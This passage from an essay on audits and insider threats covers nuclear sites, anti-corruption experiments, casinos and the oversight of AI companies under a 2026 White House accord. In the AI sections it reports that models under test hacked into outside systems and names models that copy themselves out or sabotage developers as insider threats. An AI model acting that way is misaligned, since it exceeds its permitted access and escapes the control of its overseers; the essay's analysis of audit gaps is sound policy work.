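Malmstrom's monthly test was an exam for staff, not a security audit. It is still useful evidence because the officers had passed screening for some of the most sensitive jobs in the military, and large numbers of them cheated or kept quiet about the cheating. Their commanders also learned almost nothing from the scores, because a commander can't tell which officers need more training if nearly everyone reports 100 per cent.

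The Air Force removed nine commanders for poor oversight, although it did not find that they had taken part in the cheating. It also made the monthly test pass or fail, so that officers no longer had a reason to chase a perfect score. Someone who expects to fail may still be tempted to cheat, so whoever sets the test also has to protect the questions.

Y-12 failed to keep a security test confidential a month after the break-in. The Energy Department had sent inspectors to examine the whole security organisation, and they planned to give the guards a written test of their knowledge. On the night of 29 August 2012, shortly before the guards were due to take it, inspectors found a copy in a patrol vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

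The government had emailed the test to Y-12's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, it then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". The email hadn't specifically told anyone to keep the test secret, but the document was headed "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". Oak Ridge Today reported that the inspector general didn't believe supervisors who said they had overlooked the heading. He couldn't disprove their claim that they hadn't meant to cheat. The inspectors had to postpone the test and rewrite it.

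The guard company was Wackenhut under a new name. The 2004 report had recommended better protection for test information at the same site. After the break-in, the company had at least as much reason to want good results as before. It later lost the contract.

### Faults that everyone knew about

Contractor and federal officials at Y-12 received a daily list of all faulty security equipment, including the broken camera, but nobody worked out how the faults together affected security.

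The contractors had assessed their own performance much more favourably. Since at least 2010, headquarters had received quarterly reports based on these assessments, which described physical security at the site as working well. Federal officials used the reports to give the contractors high ratings. Before the break-in, senior officials considered Y-12 one of the best-performing sites in the weapons complex.

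Repairs were delayed partly because Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" instead of "critical". The department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical. Maintenance staff at Y-12 were also busy installing an $85 million security upgrade.

When a device failed, Y-12 relied on "compensatory measures", such as sending a guard to look when an alarm sounded. Federal officials told investigators that, under a new system in which contractors largely oversaw themselves, they could no longer make the contractor repair the equipment as long as such a measure was in place. One official said the substitute could become permanent because of cost. The guard company had responded to planned budget cuts by ending nightly patrols inside the site and reducing others, so fewer guards were available to make up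 for the broken equipment.

Y-12 reclassified the cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in and soon repaired the one relevant to the intrusion. It could presumably have done both six months earlier.

This weakness belongs to the "unrepaired" class of audit failure. A daily equipment list had recorded it, so no auditor was needed to find it. The list might also have helped a thief on the staff, since it showed which cameras weren't working.

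An auditor could have found the problem in a few minutes by sorting the list of faults by age, but getting it fixed is harder. A temporary substitute should have an expiry date, and someone outside the site needs the power to restrict work in the building if the date passes. Otherwise the auditor's report may become another list of known faults, like the untracked findings about the Energy Department's insider threat programme.

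### Are audits just rituals?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, offered a more general explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can't watch a hospital treat its patients all year, so she examines the hospital's own systems for checking quality. The hospital responds by producing written procedures, targets and records for her to examine. Eventually the audit may show little more than that the hospital is easy to audit, but it still reassures the public, even if the care is poor. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" and argued that when one fails, people tend to demand more auditing instead of asking whether auditing works.

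The quarterly reports at Y-12 fit this description well, and the old audit system in Gujarat fits it even better. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits produced unreliable information. The regulator barely reviewed the reports, but most factories still paid for them every year.

The evidence from Gujarat is also the best reply to Power's account of auditing as ritual. When someone other than the audited plants chose and paid the auditors and checked their work, the same audit firms mostly reported truthfully, and the worst polluters reduced their pollution. The audits had been a ritual because of the auditors' incentives, which the regulator was able to change.

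A defender of Power could make the serious objection that trustworthiness is much harder to measure than smoke. An auditor of staff screening will tend to fall back on checking whether the site completed the forms, and paying her from a central fund wouldn't change that.

Performance tests avoid part of the problem because they check directly whether someone can, for example, take a dummy container out of the building, instead of relying on paperwork. But the Department of Energy learned very little from the mock attacks it used as performance tests at Y-12 in June 2003, because two of the guards had seen the scenarios the day before.

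## Do audits reduce insider wrongdoing, and what catches it when they do not?

No published experiment seems to have measured whether audits reduce insider incidents at nuclear, biological or chemical sites. The best evidence comes from studies of public spending, where officials steal often enough for economists to measure the losses. A village official who controls a road budget is also an insider because he has authorised access to the money.

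### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. In randomly chosen subdistricts, covering 283 of the villages, officials learned before they bought any materials that government auditors would definitely come. The other 325 villages had the usual chance of an audit, about 4 per cent.

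Once the roads were finished, engineers dug holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so his team also built four short test roads, where they knew nobody had stolen anything, to measure normal losses.

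In the villages with the usual odds of an audit, 27.7 per cent of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in the villages that expected one. Olken settles on a reduction of about eight percentage points, though his estimates range from about five to nine depending on the statistical method, and the smallest could be due to chance.

The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so those audits can't have caused the reduction by getting problems fixed. Some villages had also had an audit during construction, and they did no better than villages that had only received the warning. The threat of an audit was apparently enough to produce the reduction, which is unusually clear evidence of deterrence.

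Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were usually procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt. They rarely, if ever, had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. But they read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and the audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years.

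Some officials may also have switched to a kind of corruption that the auditors didn't check. In the audited villages, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in the other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large increases, because only about 30 per cent of households had such work. Olken thinks favouritism was probably replacing theft, but he can't rule out that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. An insider at a laboratory might similarly respond to an audit of the freezers by taking material from somewhere the audit doesn't cover.

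The audits were worth the money. Each cost about $335, and officials took about $468 less per village. But the experiment covered only one round of audits, and Olken warns that officials who meet the same auditors every year may learn to bribe them.

### Audits by lottery in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each one to check how it had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, analysed 983 of these audits from 2006 to 2013. They compared municipalities having their first audit with those that had been audited before. Because the lottery assigned the audits, the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

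Auditors found 7.9 per cent fewer corrupt acts in the municipalities with a previous audit. The true reduction could plausibly be from 2 to 13 per cent.

The study found no clear change in mismanagement, such as badly stored medical supplies. This is consistent with audits working mainly by deterrence, so fear of the auditor may not prevent laboratory accidents.

An audit also raised the likelihood of a later police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20 per cent, with the increase concentrated in places that had a judicial district. In Avis and colleagues' model of how mayors behave, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 per cent of the reduction in corruption. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the Indonesian results also suggest that audits deter people mainly when they may lead to unpleasant consequences.

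Unlike Olken's study, the Brazilian study measured corruption by what the auditors found, so mayors who had learned to hide theft better would look more honest. The economists checked whether the kinds of corruption had changed and saw no sign of it, which is reassuring but can't rule out better concealment.

But the 7.9 per cent probably understates the programme's full effect. Every municipality in the comparison was at risk of an audit, so the figure measures only the additional effect of having already had one. News of audits also spread. In places with a local AM radio station, each additional neighbouring municipality audited was associated with a further 7.5 per cent reduction.

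Avis and colleagues also describe two related studies. In one, Brazil's audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. In the other, audits published just before elections in Puerto Rico reduced corruption only temporarily. In the main Brazilian study, the reduction was about as large two or more mayoral terms after an audit as it was one term after.

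These results and the Gujarat experiment, in which more honest auditing reduced pollution, are good evidence that audits can reduce wrongdoing. This evidence is less helpful for predicting what an audit would do at a plutonium store. The officials stole small amounts for financial gain and wanted to keep their jobs, so they had good reason to worry about an auditor. Leonid Smirnov, who stole uranium in the hope of buying a refrigerator, resembles them in some ways, but Rodney Wilkinson, who bombed Koeberg and fled the country, does not. A reduction of 8 or even 30 per cent is also much less reassuring when a single theft could kill thousands of people.

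### Why famous failures can't measure the value of audits

Suppose insiders at many audited sites would have caused 40 serious incidents in a decade without audits, and audits prevented 30 of them. The public would hear about the ten that happened, all at audited sites, but nobody would hear about the other 30, since a technician who decides not to steal because the auditors are coming leaves no record.

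The ten failures would also get far more attention than an ordinary year at a well-run site. But much of the record is secret, and according to Camp and Williams, the most thorough public account of insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites covers only seven.

Defenders of audits can exploit this problem too, by claiming that an audit prevented incidents that never happened. But a site with no audits can also have no incidents. To tell whether audits made the difference, researchers would need records from every site, including those where nothing went wrong. The records would have to show what each audit covered, what it found, when the site fixed it, and what incidents or near misses followed. Researchers would also need some sites to have had more or better audits for reasons unrelated to their risk. Regulators usually inspect the riskier sites more often, which can make inspections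 look as if they cause trouble. Assigning audits by lottery, as Brazil did, would avoid this bias.

Even with perfect records, serious incidents are probably too rare. If a proportion p₁ of sites have an incident each year with ordinary audits and p₂ with better ones, the number of site-years needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose better audits would halve the rate of serious incidents from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent. Researchers would need about 4,700 site-years in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If they split the 230 American organisations registered to hold select agents in half, the study would take about 40 years.

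Small tests would give an answer much sooner. Suppose testers can carry a dummy vial out of the building 30 per cent of the time at laboratories with ordinary audits and 20 per cent at those with better ones. The same formula gives about 290 tests in each group, or roughly three per laboratory. The study would need somewhat more than that, because tests at the same laboratory tend to have similar results. It would measure how well the controls work, which isn't quite the same as how many thefts they prevent, but it could be finished in a year.

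Sharing incident reports would also help. *Preventing Insider Theft* (Bunn and Glynn, 2013), a study of security at casinos and drug manufacturers, describes a database to which drug companies voluntarily report crimes. Its operators put companies with similar incidents in touch, although for thefts they concentrate on those worth at least $100,000. American nuclear plants have had a stronger system for safety since the Three Mile Island accident. Each plant must report safety incidents to an industry body, which circulates the lessons and rates how well every plant applies them. Bunn and Glynn knew of nothing comparable for nuclear security.

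### How employers discover fraud

The best-known figures on how employers catch dishonest staff come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and 43 per cent of cases came to light through a tip, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Tips also exposed 43 per cent of cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

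Internal audit uncovered the second-highest number of fraud cases. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many, which puts internal audit's share at about 15 per cent. External audit uncovered a smaller share.

The figures show which method detected each fraud first, not that a tip line is three times as good as an audit. If a colleague reports a fraud in March, it counts as detected by a tip, even if an auditor would have found it in June. The figures also leave out frauds that were deterred because people expected an audit, and deterrence was the main effect in Indonesia.

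The sample also includes only cases that the association's members investigated, so it omits frauds that employers dealt with quietly and, more importantly, frauds that nobody discovered. If some kinds of theft escape both colleagues and auditors, the survey can't show how common they are. The association reports that employers with anti-fraud controls had lower losses and found frauds sooner, but these employers may simply be better run.

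Tips may be less common at a weapons plant than in an ordinary business, because a plutonium vault has no customers to report a shortage. Employees supplied 55 per cent of tips, customers 21 per cent and suppliers 11 per cent, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Employees' tips alone account for about 24 per cent of the frauds, which is still more than internal audit, but by a much smaller margin.

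Olken's experiment also tested ways of getting ordinary people to report theft. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. This reduced the amount missing from wages but not from building materials, probably because workers wanted the wages that officials owed them. The road belonged to everyone, so nobody had as strong a reason to argue about missing gravel. Staff who notice a colleague breaking a security rule similarly have little personal reason to report it.

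In other villages the team also gave out anonymous comment forms. These reduced missing spending by roughly five to nine percentage points when schools distributed them, though the evidence is only moderately strong. The forms had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads distributed them, apparently because the heads gave them to people who would comment favourably. A site's reporting line should therefore bypass the managers whom staff might want to report.

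### What casinos and drug manufacturers do

Bunn and Glynn interviewed security managers at several American casinos and at companies that make or distribute a narcotic with a high street value. Casino managers assume that somebody is always trying to steal, and that dealers, waitresses and cashiers may well be thieves. One manager said that rejecting everyone with a questionable past would mean turning away 90 per cent of applicants in Las Vegas.

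Casinos therefore rely heavily on controlling the money. A cashier and a security employee must both agree before either enters the vault. When cash or chips move, the person who hands them over and the person who receives them both sign for the amount. At least once a day, staff take the cash to a special room where two people from different organisations count it, typically a cashier and someone from the state gaming commission. Cameras cover the vault, the counting room and every gaming table. The people watching the screens are separate from the guards and don't report to the casino's general manager, in case the manager is stealing.

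Drug manufacturers use similar controls and add some of their own. Two people weigh the active ingredient when it leaves the vault and again when it reaches the production line. Factories work in small batches, so a loss is easier to measure and trace. If a machine jams and drops pills on the floor, workers stop the line and account for every one. Inspectors test pills from each batch. If the pills contain too little of the drug and nobody can find a mixing error, security staff investigate a possible theft.

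Casinos and drug companies treat small losses differently. Casino managers thought a cashier could probably take a few hundred dollars a day unnoticed, and considered most theft on that scale too expensive to stop. One casino dismisses cashiers whose counts are wrong by more than a set amount over 12 months, so a cashier who knows the limit can steal just below it, much as Smirnov did with uranium. Drug companies are stricter because a black market in their product could bring in the regulator, which can close the factory. Even so, some manufacturers put about 1,005 pills in a bottle of 1,000 to be sure of meeting the contracted weight. Distributors treat the extras as a windfall, and a thief could take them without causing a shortage.

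None of this shows how much theft the controls prevent. Bunn and Glynn spoke to a small number of managers, all anonymous and all describing their own systems, and they had no theft rates to compare. Casino staff still steal. ASIS International's *When the Chips Are Down* (2009) describes three slot-machine technicians in Las Vegas who generated false jackpots and took an estimated $1 million or more before anyone caught them. An investigator interviewed for the article thought casinos caught "only a drop in the bucket".

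### What could nuclear and biological sites copy?

Some casino practices would cost a nuclear site very little. Everyone who handles material could sign for the quantity. The two people who open a vault could come from different departments, since colleagues who rarely meet are less likely to trust each other enough to plan a theft. When Bunn visited Pantex, the American weapons plant, in 1995, operations staff held the key to one lock on the warhead bunkers and security staff held the other. Smaller batches would help with bulk material for the same reason that frequent balancing does, but they would slow production, which matters more at a large reprocessing plant than at a research institute with a few kilograms.

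Pathogen laboratories would gain less from counting, but they could install cameras over the freezers and workbenches at modest cost. A camera might not show a scientist taking a small sample of bacteria, but it would show that she was alone with the culture at midnight, and an auditor could compare the footage with the work planned for that day. Assigning her a permanent partner from another department would be much more expensive. If she works 20 hours a week in a containment laboratory, somebody else with the right training must spend 20 hours watching her, and a small laboratory might have to cancel experiments as a result.

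The harm to trust is harder to estimate. Bunn and Glynn suspect, but offer no measurements to show, that constant surveillance makes casino staff less loyal, more willing to steal and less likely to report weaknesses. If they are right, a laboratory that copied casinos too closely could lose the tips that catch many thieves. However, several casino managers said that anonymous tip lines were among their most productive security programmes, so surveillance evidently doesn't stop everyone from reporting.

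Managers at drug companies put great faith in employees' professional licences, but some doctors and nurses steal drugs even though they risk losing their licences. Scientists with long careers and good publications can attract the same uncritical trust.

Scientists will probably accept cameras trained on the material more readily than investigations of their private lives, especially if the director works under the same cameras. Managers can also give staff fewer reasons for resentment. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, cite a study in which 92 per cent of computer sabotage cases followed a bad experience at work. They argue that listening to complaints, and sometimes acting on them, can greatly reduce disgruntlement. It would also give staff some reason to believe that managers won't ignore a report about a missing vial.

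## What have AI companies promised to have audited?

AI companies' biggest joint promise about outside audits, an accord signed at the White House in September 2026, is about monitoring models rather than staff. Yet the companies have at least as much reason as pathogen laboratories to monitor their staff, because an engineer who can read a model's weights can copy them and leave the originals untouched. Some company policies and laws cover insiders, but few require an outsider to check the controls.

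### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The administration also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

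The text fills about a page. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable kind, to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
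2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording reproduced by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

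The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The concern with hacking clearly arose because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models under test had got into outside systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" for the board committee to meet and review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had bought earlier in the year.

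These dates mean that a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will presumably use. The board committee may then meet before the auditor has found anything, so the committee's first review of compliance could rest entirely on what the company's own staff tell it.

### Does the accord cover employees?

The accord doesn't mention theft or sabotage by staff, or the security of model weights. If an engineer at one of the six companies copied the weights of an unreleased model to a private server, the controls in the first layer could all be working as intended, because no model would have misbehaved. The auditor in the third layer checks those controls and would have no duty to look for anything else.

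The accord covers AI agents with authorised access to a company's computers, because its first layer is meant to stop them from reaching systems they shouldn't. This is a reasonable priority after several agents reached such systems over the summer.

The audit might also catch some human sabotage indirectly. For example, an auditor who tested the monitoring on a training run could notice that an engineer had switched it off. In the first layer, "cybersecurity" seems to mean something a model might be dangerously good at, since it is listed alongside biology and chemistry. A generous reading might also include the company's own defences, but a company could reasonably leave its defences against staff out of the audit.

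A theft of weights by an employee would then be out of scope under the classes used for nuclear and biological sites. The accord doesn't require wider terms, but a company could easily give them to its auditor by adding "including by employees and contractors" to the contract.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord doesn't define who may carry out the audit, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors. A company could hire an accounting firm, a cybersecurity firm or a non-profit group that tests models, and these would do very different work.

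"Independent" has no definition either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a hypothetical firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow audit scope, and then issues a favourable report on the same controls. That would seem to satisfy the accord. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of their work. Her company sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain customers from such rules, but the gap is real. Gujarat's factories illustrate the risk of letting the audited company choose and pay its auditor.

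The accord doesn't require a company to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the public may learn only that an audit took place. The companies say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but that seems inconsistent with a report that nobody outside the company can read. Some of the report would have to stay secret, but a summary of what the auditor did and didn't examine would reveal much less than the full report.

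There is also no date by which the auditor must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

If the auditor finds a serious weakness, the board committee must make sure the company fixes it. The accord sets no deadline or penalty, and doesn't say whether the company must stop using the model in the meantime. It also has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Energy Department didn't formally track its reviewers' findings on insider threats, so somebody outside the company needs to be able to insist that it fixes the problems auditors find.

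The accord's phrase "operating as intended" also leaves a gap, because an auditor need only check whether the controls do what the company meant them to do, not whether they are adequate to the threat. If a company intends its monitoring to examine one in every hundred of its agents' actions, and it does, the auditor can report success even if that is far too few.

The December wording makes the auditor's job even less clear, because the White House now says the external auditor's purpose is to "monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is different from checking whether the people who monitor it do so properly. This may just be loose drafting in a press statement, but a company that took it literally could hire a firm to run extra tests on its models and never let it see the internal controls.

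### Is it worth having?

Supporters can point out that the leaders of six rival companies have publicly signed an accord accepting that an outsider should check their controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, as saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that trust and innovation don't conflict. Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

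The fourth layer, a board committee that hears directly from the checkers, may turn out to be the most useful. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the problem, but they had no way to take their warnings past the executives. A board committee would give them one, provided its members want to hear the warnings.

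Critics think the companies will behave differently only if somebody can punish them. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the risks will fall only with robust legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. Trump calls the accord "morally binding" and expects the companies to police themselves. The evidence from other fields mostly supports Pascal. If the economists' model is right, audits in Brazil reduced corruption largely because they could lead to prosecution. American health-care organisations that assessed their own protection of patient records often lacked basic safeguards.

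Trump also remarked that models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to examine them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, raises a similar worry, that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious difficulty for auditing a model's behaviour, but much less of one for auditing the staff. An auditor can use decades-old methods to check which employees can copy a file and whether anybody would notice.

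The accord could still lead to firmer rules, since its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". An industry body might also work out the details. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing one that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay, basing it on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Its remit, as described so far, is testing models, so security against insiders would have to be added.

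### What the companies' own policies add

Each of the leading developers also publishes a safety framework, which describes the risks it tracks and what it will do about them. These frameworks go further on insiders than the accord does. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels that are useful for comparing them, each defined by the attackers a company could probably stop. A company at level 2 should stop professional hackers who aren't trying especially hard. Level 3 adds criminal gangs and insiders. A company at level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable intelligence services, which can recruit or coerce insiders.

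**Anthropic.** Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In May 2025, the company narrowed the security standard for its strongest models to exclude "sophisticated insiders", roughly meaning staff with lasting access to the systems that process model weights, who are best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic (2026) reversed this in February with version 3.0, which it describes as a voluntary framework. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats, and the company recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

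The recommendation covers more people than the commitment does. thezvi is surprised that Anthropic wouldn't aim to do at least what it thinks everyone should be required to do. It makes sense to plan for a dishonest chief executive, because the isotope thieves at Elektrokhimpribor included the director of production, and a control that senior managers can waive doesn't protect against them.

Anthropic also promises the most outside review. It publishes risk reports, which explain what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what the company has done about it. Version 3.4 has a section on external review of these reports, covering the choice of reviewers, their timing and access, and the contents of a review. When version 3.0 came out, Blockchain News reported that reviewers would get "unredacted or minimally-redacted access" and would criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but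 that its models at the time didn't trigger the requirement. The same article describes a plan to keep comprehensive records of critical AI development and have an AI search them for insider threats. That could be powerful, but somebody would need to check who can edit the records and whether the AI can be trusted.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has separate sections on managing security risk, on input from external experts and on assessing the framework itself. Its risk tiers cover cyber offence, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These tiers all concern what a model could do or help someone to do. OpenAI (2026) says the framework shows how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The EU's code calls for developers to plan for insiders, so a framework that follows the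 code has to include insiders among the adversaries it considers.

OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, still defines the dangerous capabilities that the company tracks. Its list of possible security controls includes regular checks by third-party auditors, which is closer to a real security audit than anything in the accord. But listing a possible control is weaker than promising to carry it out on a set date and publish the result. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August, after an unreleased model got into external systems during cyber testing.

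**Google DeepMind.** Version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, leaves room for outside experts but doesn't commit the company to an outside audit of its security. The framework ties security to RAND's levels. For instance, it recommends about level 2 for models that can give serious help with a biological or cyber attack, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND's levels cover insider threats only from level 3, so a model could be capable of helping to build a biological weapon while its recommended security wasn't designed to stop a malicious employee from taking it. Google may well do more in practice, and it has long experience of protecting data from its own staff.

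A company can rewrite any of these documents whenever it likes, as Anthropic's changes of 2025 and 2026 show. Laws are harder to rewrite.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules apply to the largest developers, and none of them requires a full outside audit of security against insiders.

| | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
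| Status | A voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Insiders | Names insider threats, including from models | Names "internal or external parties" who might alter or take unreleased weights | Much the same as California |
| Outside checks | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions; outside security reviews where needed | The company must describe how it uses third parties | Much the same as California |
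| Time limit for reporting an incident | Five days for a serious breach such as stolen weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU code is the most specific about insiders. It asks developers to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights, and to train staff to recognise and report insider threats. It also treats a model that copies itself to outside systems or sabotages its developer's work as an insider threat. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The AI Act still requires companies that haven't signed to give their riskiest models adequate cybersecurity, but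 they can show that they do so in another way.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state can enforce what the framework promises, so a company that promises to restrict access to its weights and doesn't do so has broken the law. A company can still promise little, because it writes its own framework. The framework has to cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but the law doesn't specify how much a third party must be allowed to see.

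Under California's reporting rule, unauthorised copying of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The definition therefore doesn't cover an engineer who sells an unreleased model to a foreign government if nobody has been hurt. Under the EU code, companies should report the theft itself within days, which is more useful because it allows a response before anyone uses the model.

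One provision of SB 53 fits the evidence on insiders. Large developers must give staff who work on the most serious risks a way to report dangers anonymously, update the person who made the report, and pass the reports to directors. This channel is meant for reports about the company's own conduct, but employees could presumably use it to report that management is ignoring a colleague's suspicious behaviour.

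How strict the law is in practice will depend on decisions California has not yet made. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that these decisions will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

### What ordinary security certificates examine

Technology companies already pay for outside checks of their security, mainly so that business customers will trust them with data. The two best known are SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

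A SOC 2 report is written by an accounting firm, using criteria set by the American accountants' professional body. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountants give an opinion on them. Every report must cover security, and it can also cover other subjects, such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. For example, if the company says it closes employees' accounts within 24 hours of their departure, the auditor may pick 25 people who left during the period and check when each account was closed.

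That test is useful because some computer saboteurs have been former employees whose access nobody had disabled. But the company chooses most of the controls and decides which systems the report covers. A report about a chatbot service for business customers needn't cover the research cluster used to train the next model, even though that cluster may hold the most valuable weights.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification assesses its risks, decides how to address them, and compares its choices with a list of 93 controls, giving reasons for any it leaves out. These include screening staff, separating duties, limiting access and preventing data leaks, so the list covers much of what an insider might exploit. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The certifier mainly examines whether the company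 has a sound process for managing risk. Again, the company sets the scope.

Both certificates are therefore better evidence about insiders than an audit that met only the accord's wording, provided their scope includes the weights. Neither requires the auditor to try to steal the weights. Desai describes a new offering that combines SOC 2 with a certificate for AI agents and repeats the technical tests every quarter. This should help with models that change often, but the tests cover only the agents, so a company could pass while one of its engineers was secretly copying files.

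### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a way to describe how much an audit can be trusted. They want auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to examine the whole organisation, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage runs a non-profit institute that campaigns for such audits but doesn't sell them.

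The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the auditor has limited time and access and must take much on trust, as outside evaluators of AI models do today. Higher levels give the auditor more access and leave less to trust. Level 4 should be strong enough to support a treaty between governments that suspect each other of cheating, so the auditor must be able to detect deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

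The levels would make it much easier to compare two companies that had both "hired an external auditor". They describe how confident a reader can be in the findings, so the reader still has to check the scope separately. A level 3 audit of a model's behaviour could leave out whether staff can steal the model. The lower levels are particularly weak against insiders, because the staff who gather evidence for the auditor may include the thief, as when Leonid Smirnov stole uranium while keeping the uranium accounts himself.

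At any level, readers need the auditor's reasons as well as her verdict. Suppose a company concludes that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the auditor agrees, but only because the models aren't yet capable enough, not because she trusts the safeguards. Readers of a certificate that recorded only her agreement wouldn't learn that the reason for it may not last. Similarly, an auditor might approve staff controls because only 20 people can read the weights, and the same controls might be inadequate once 200 can.

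## What would an audit need to test to reduce insider risk at an AI company?

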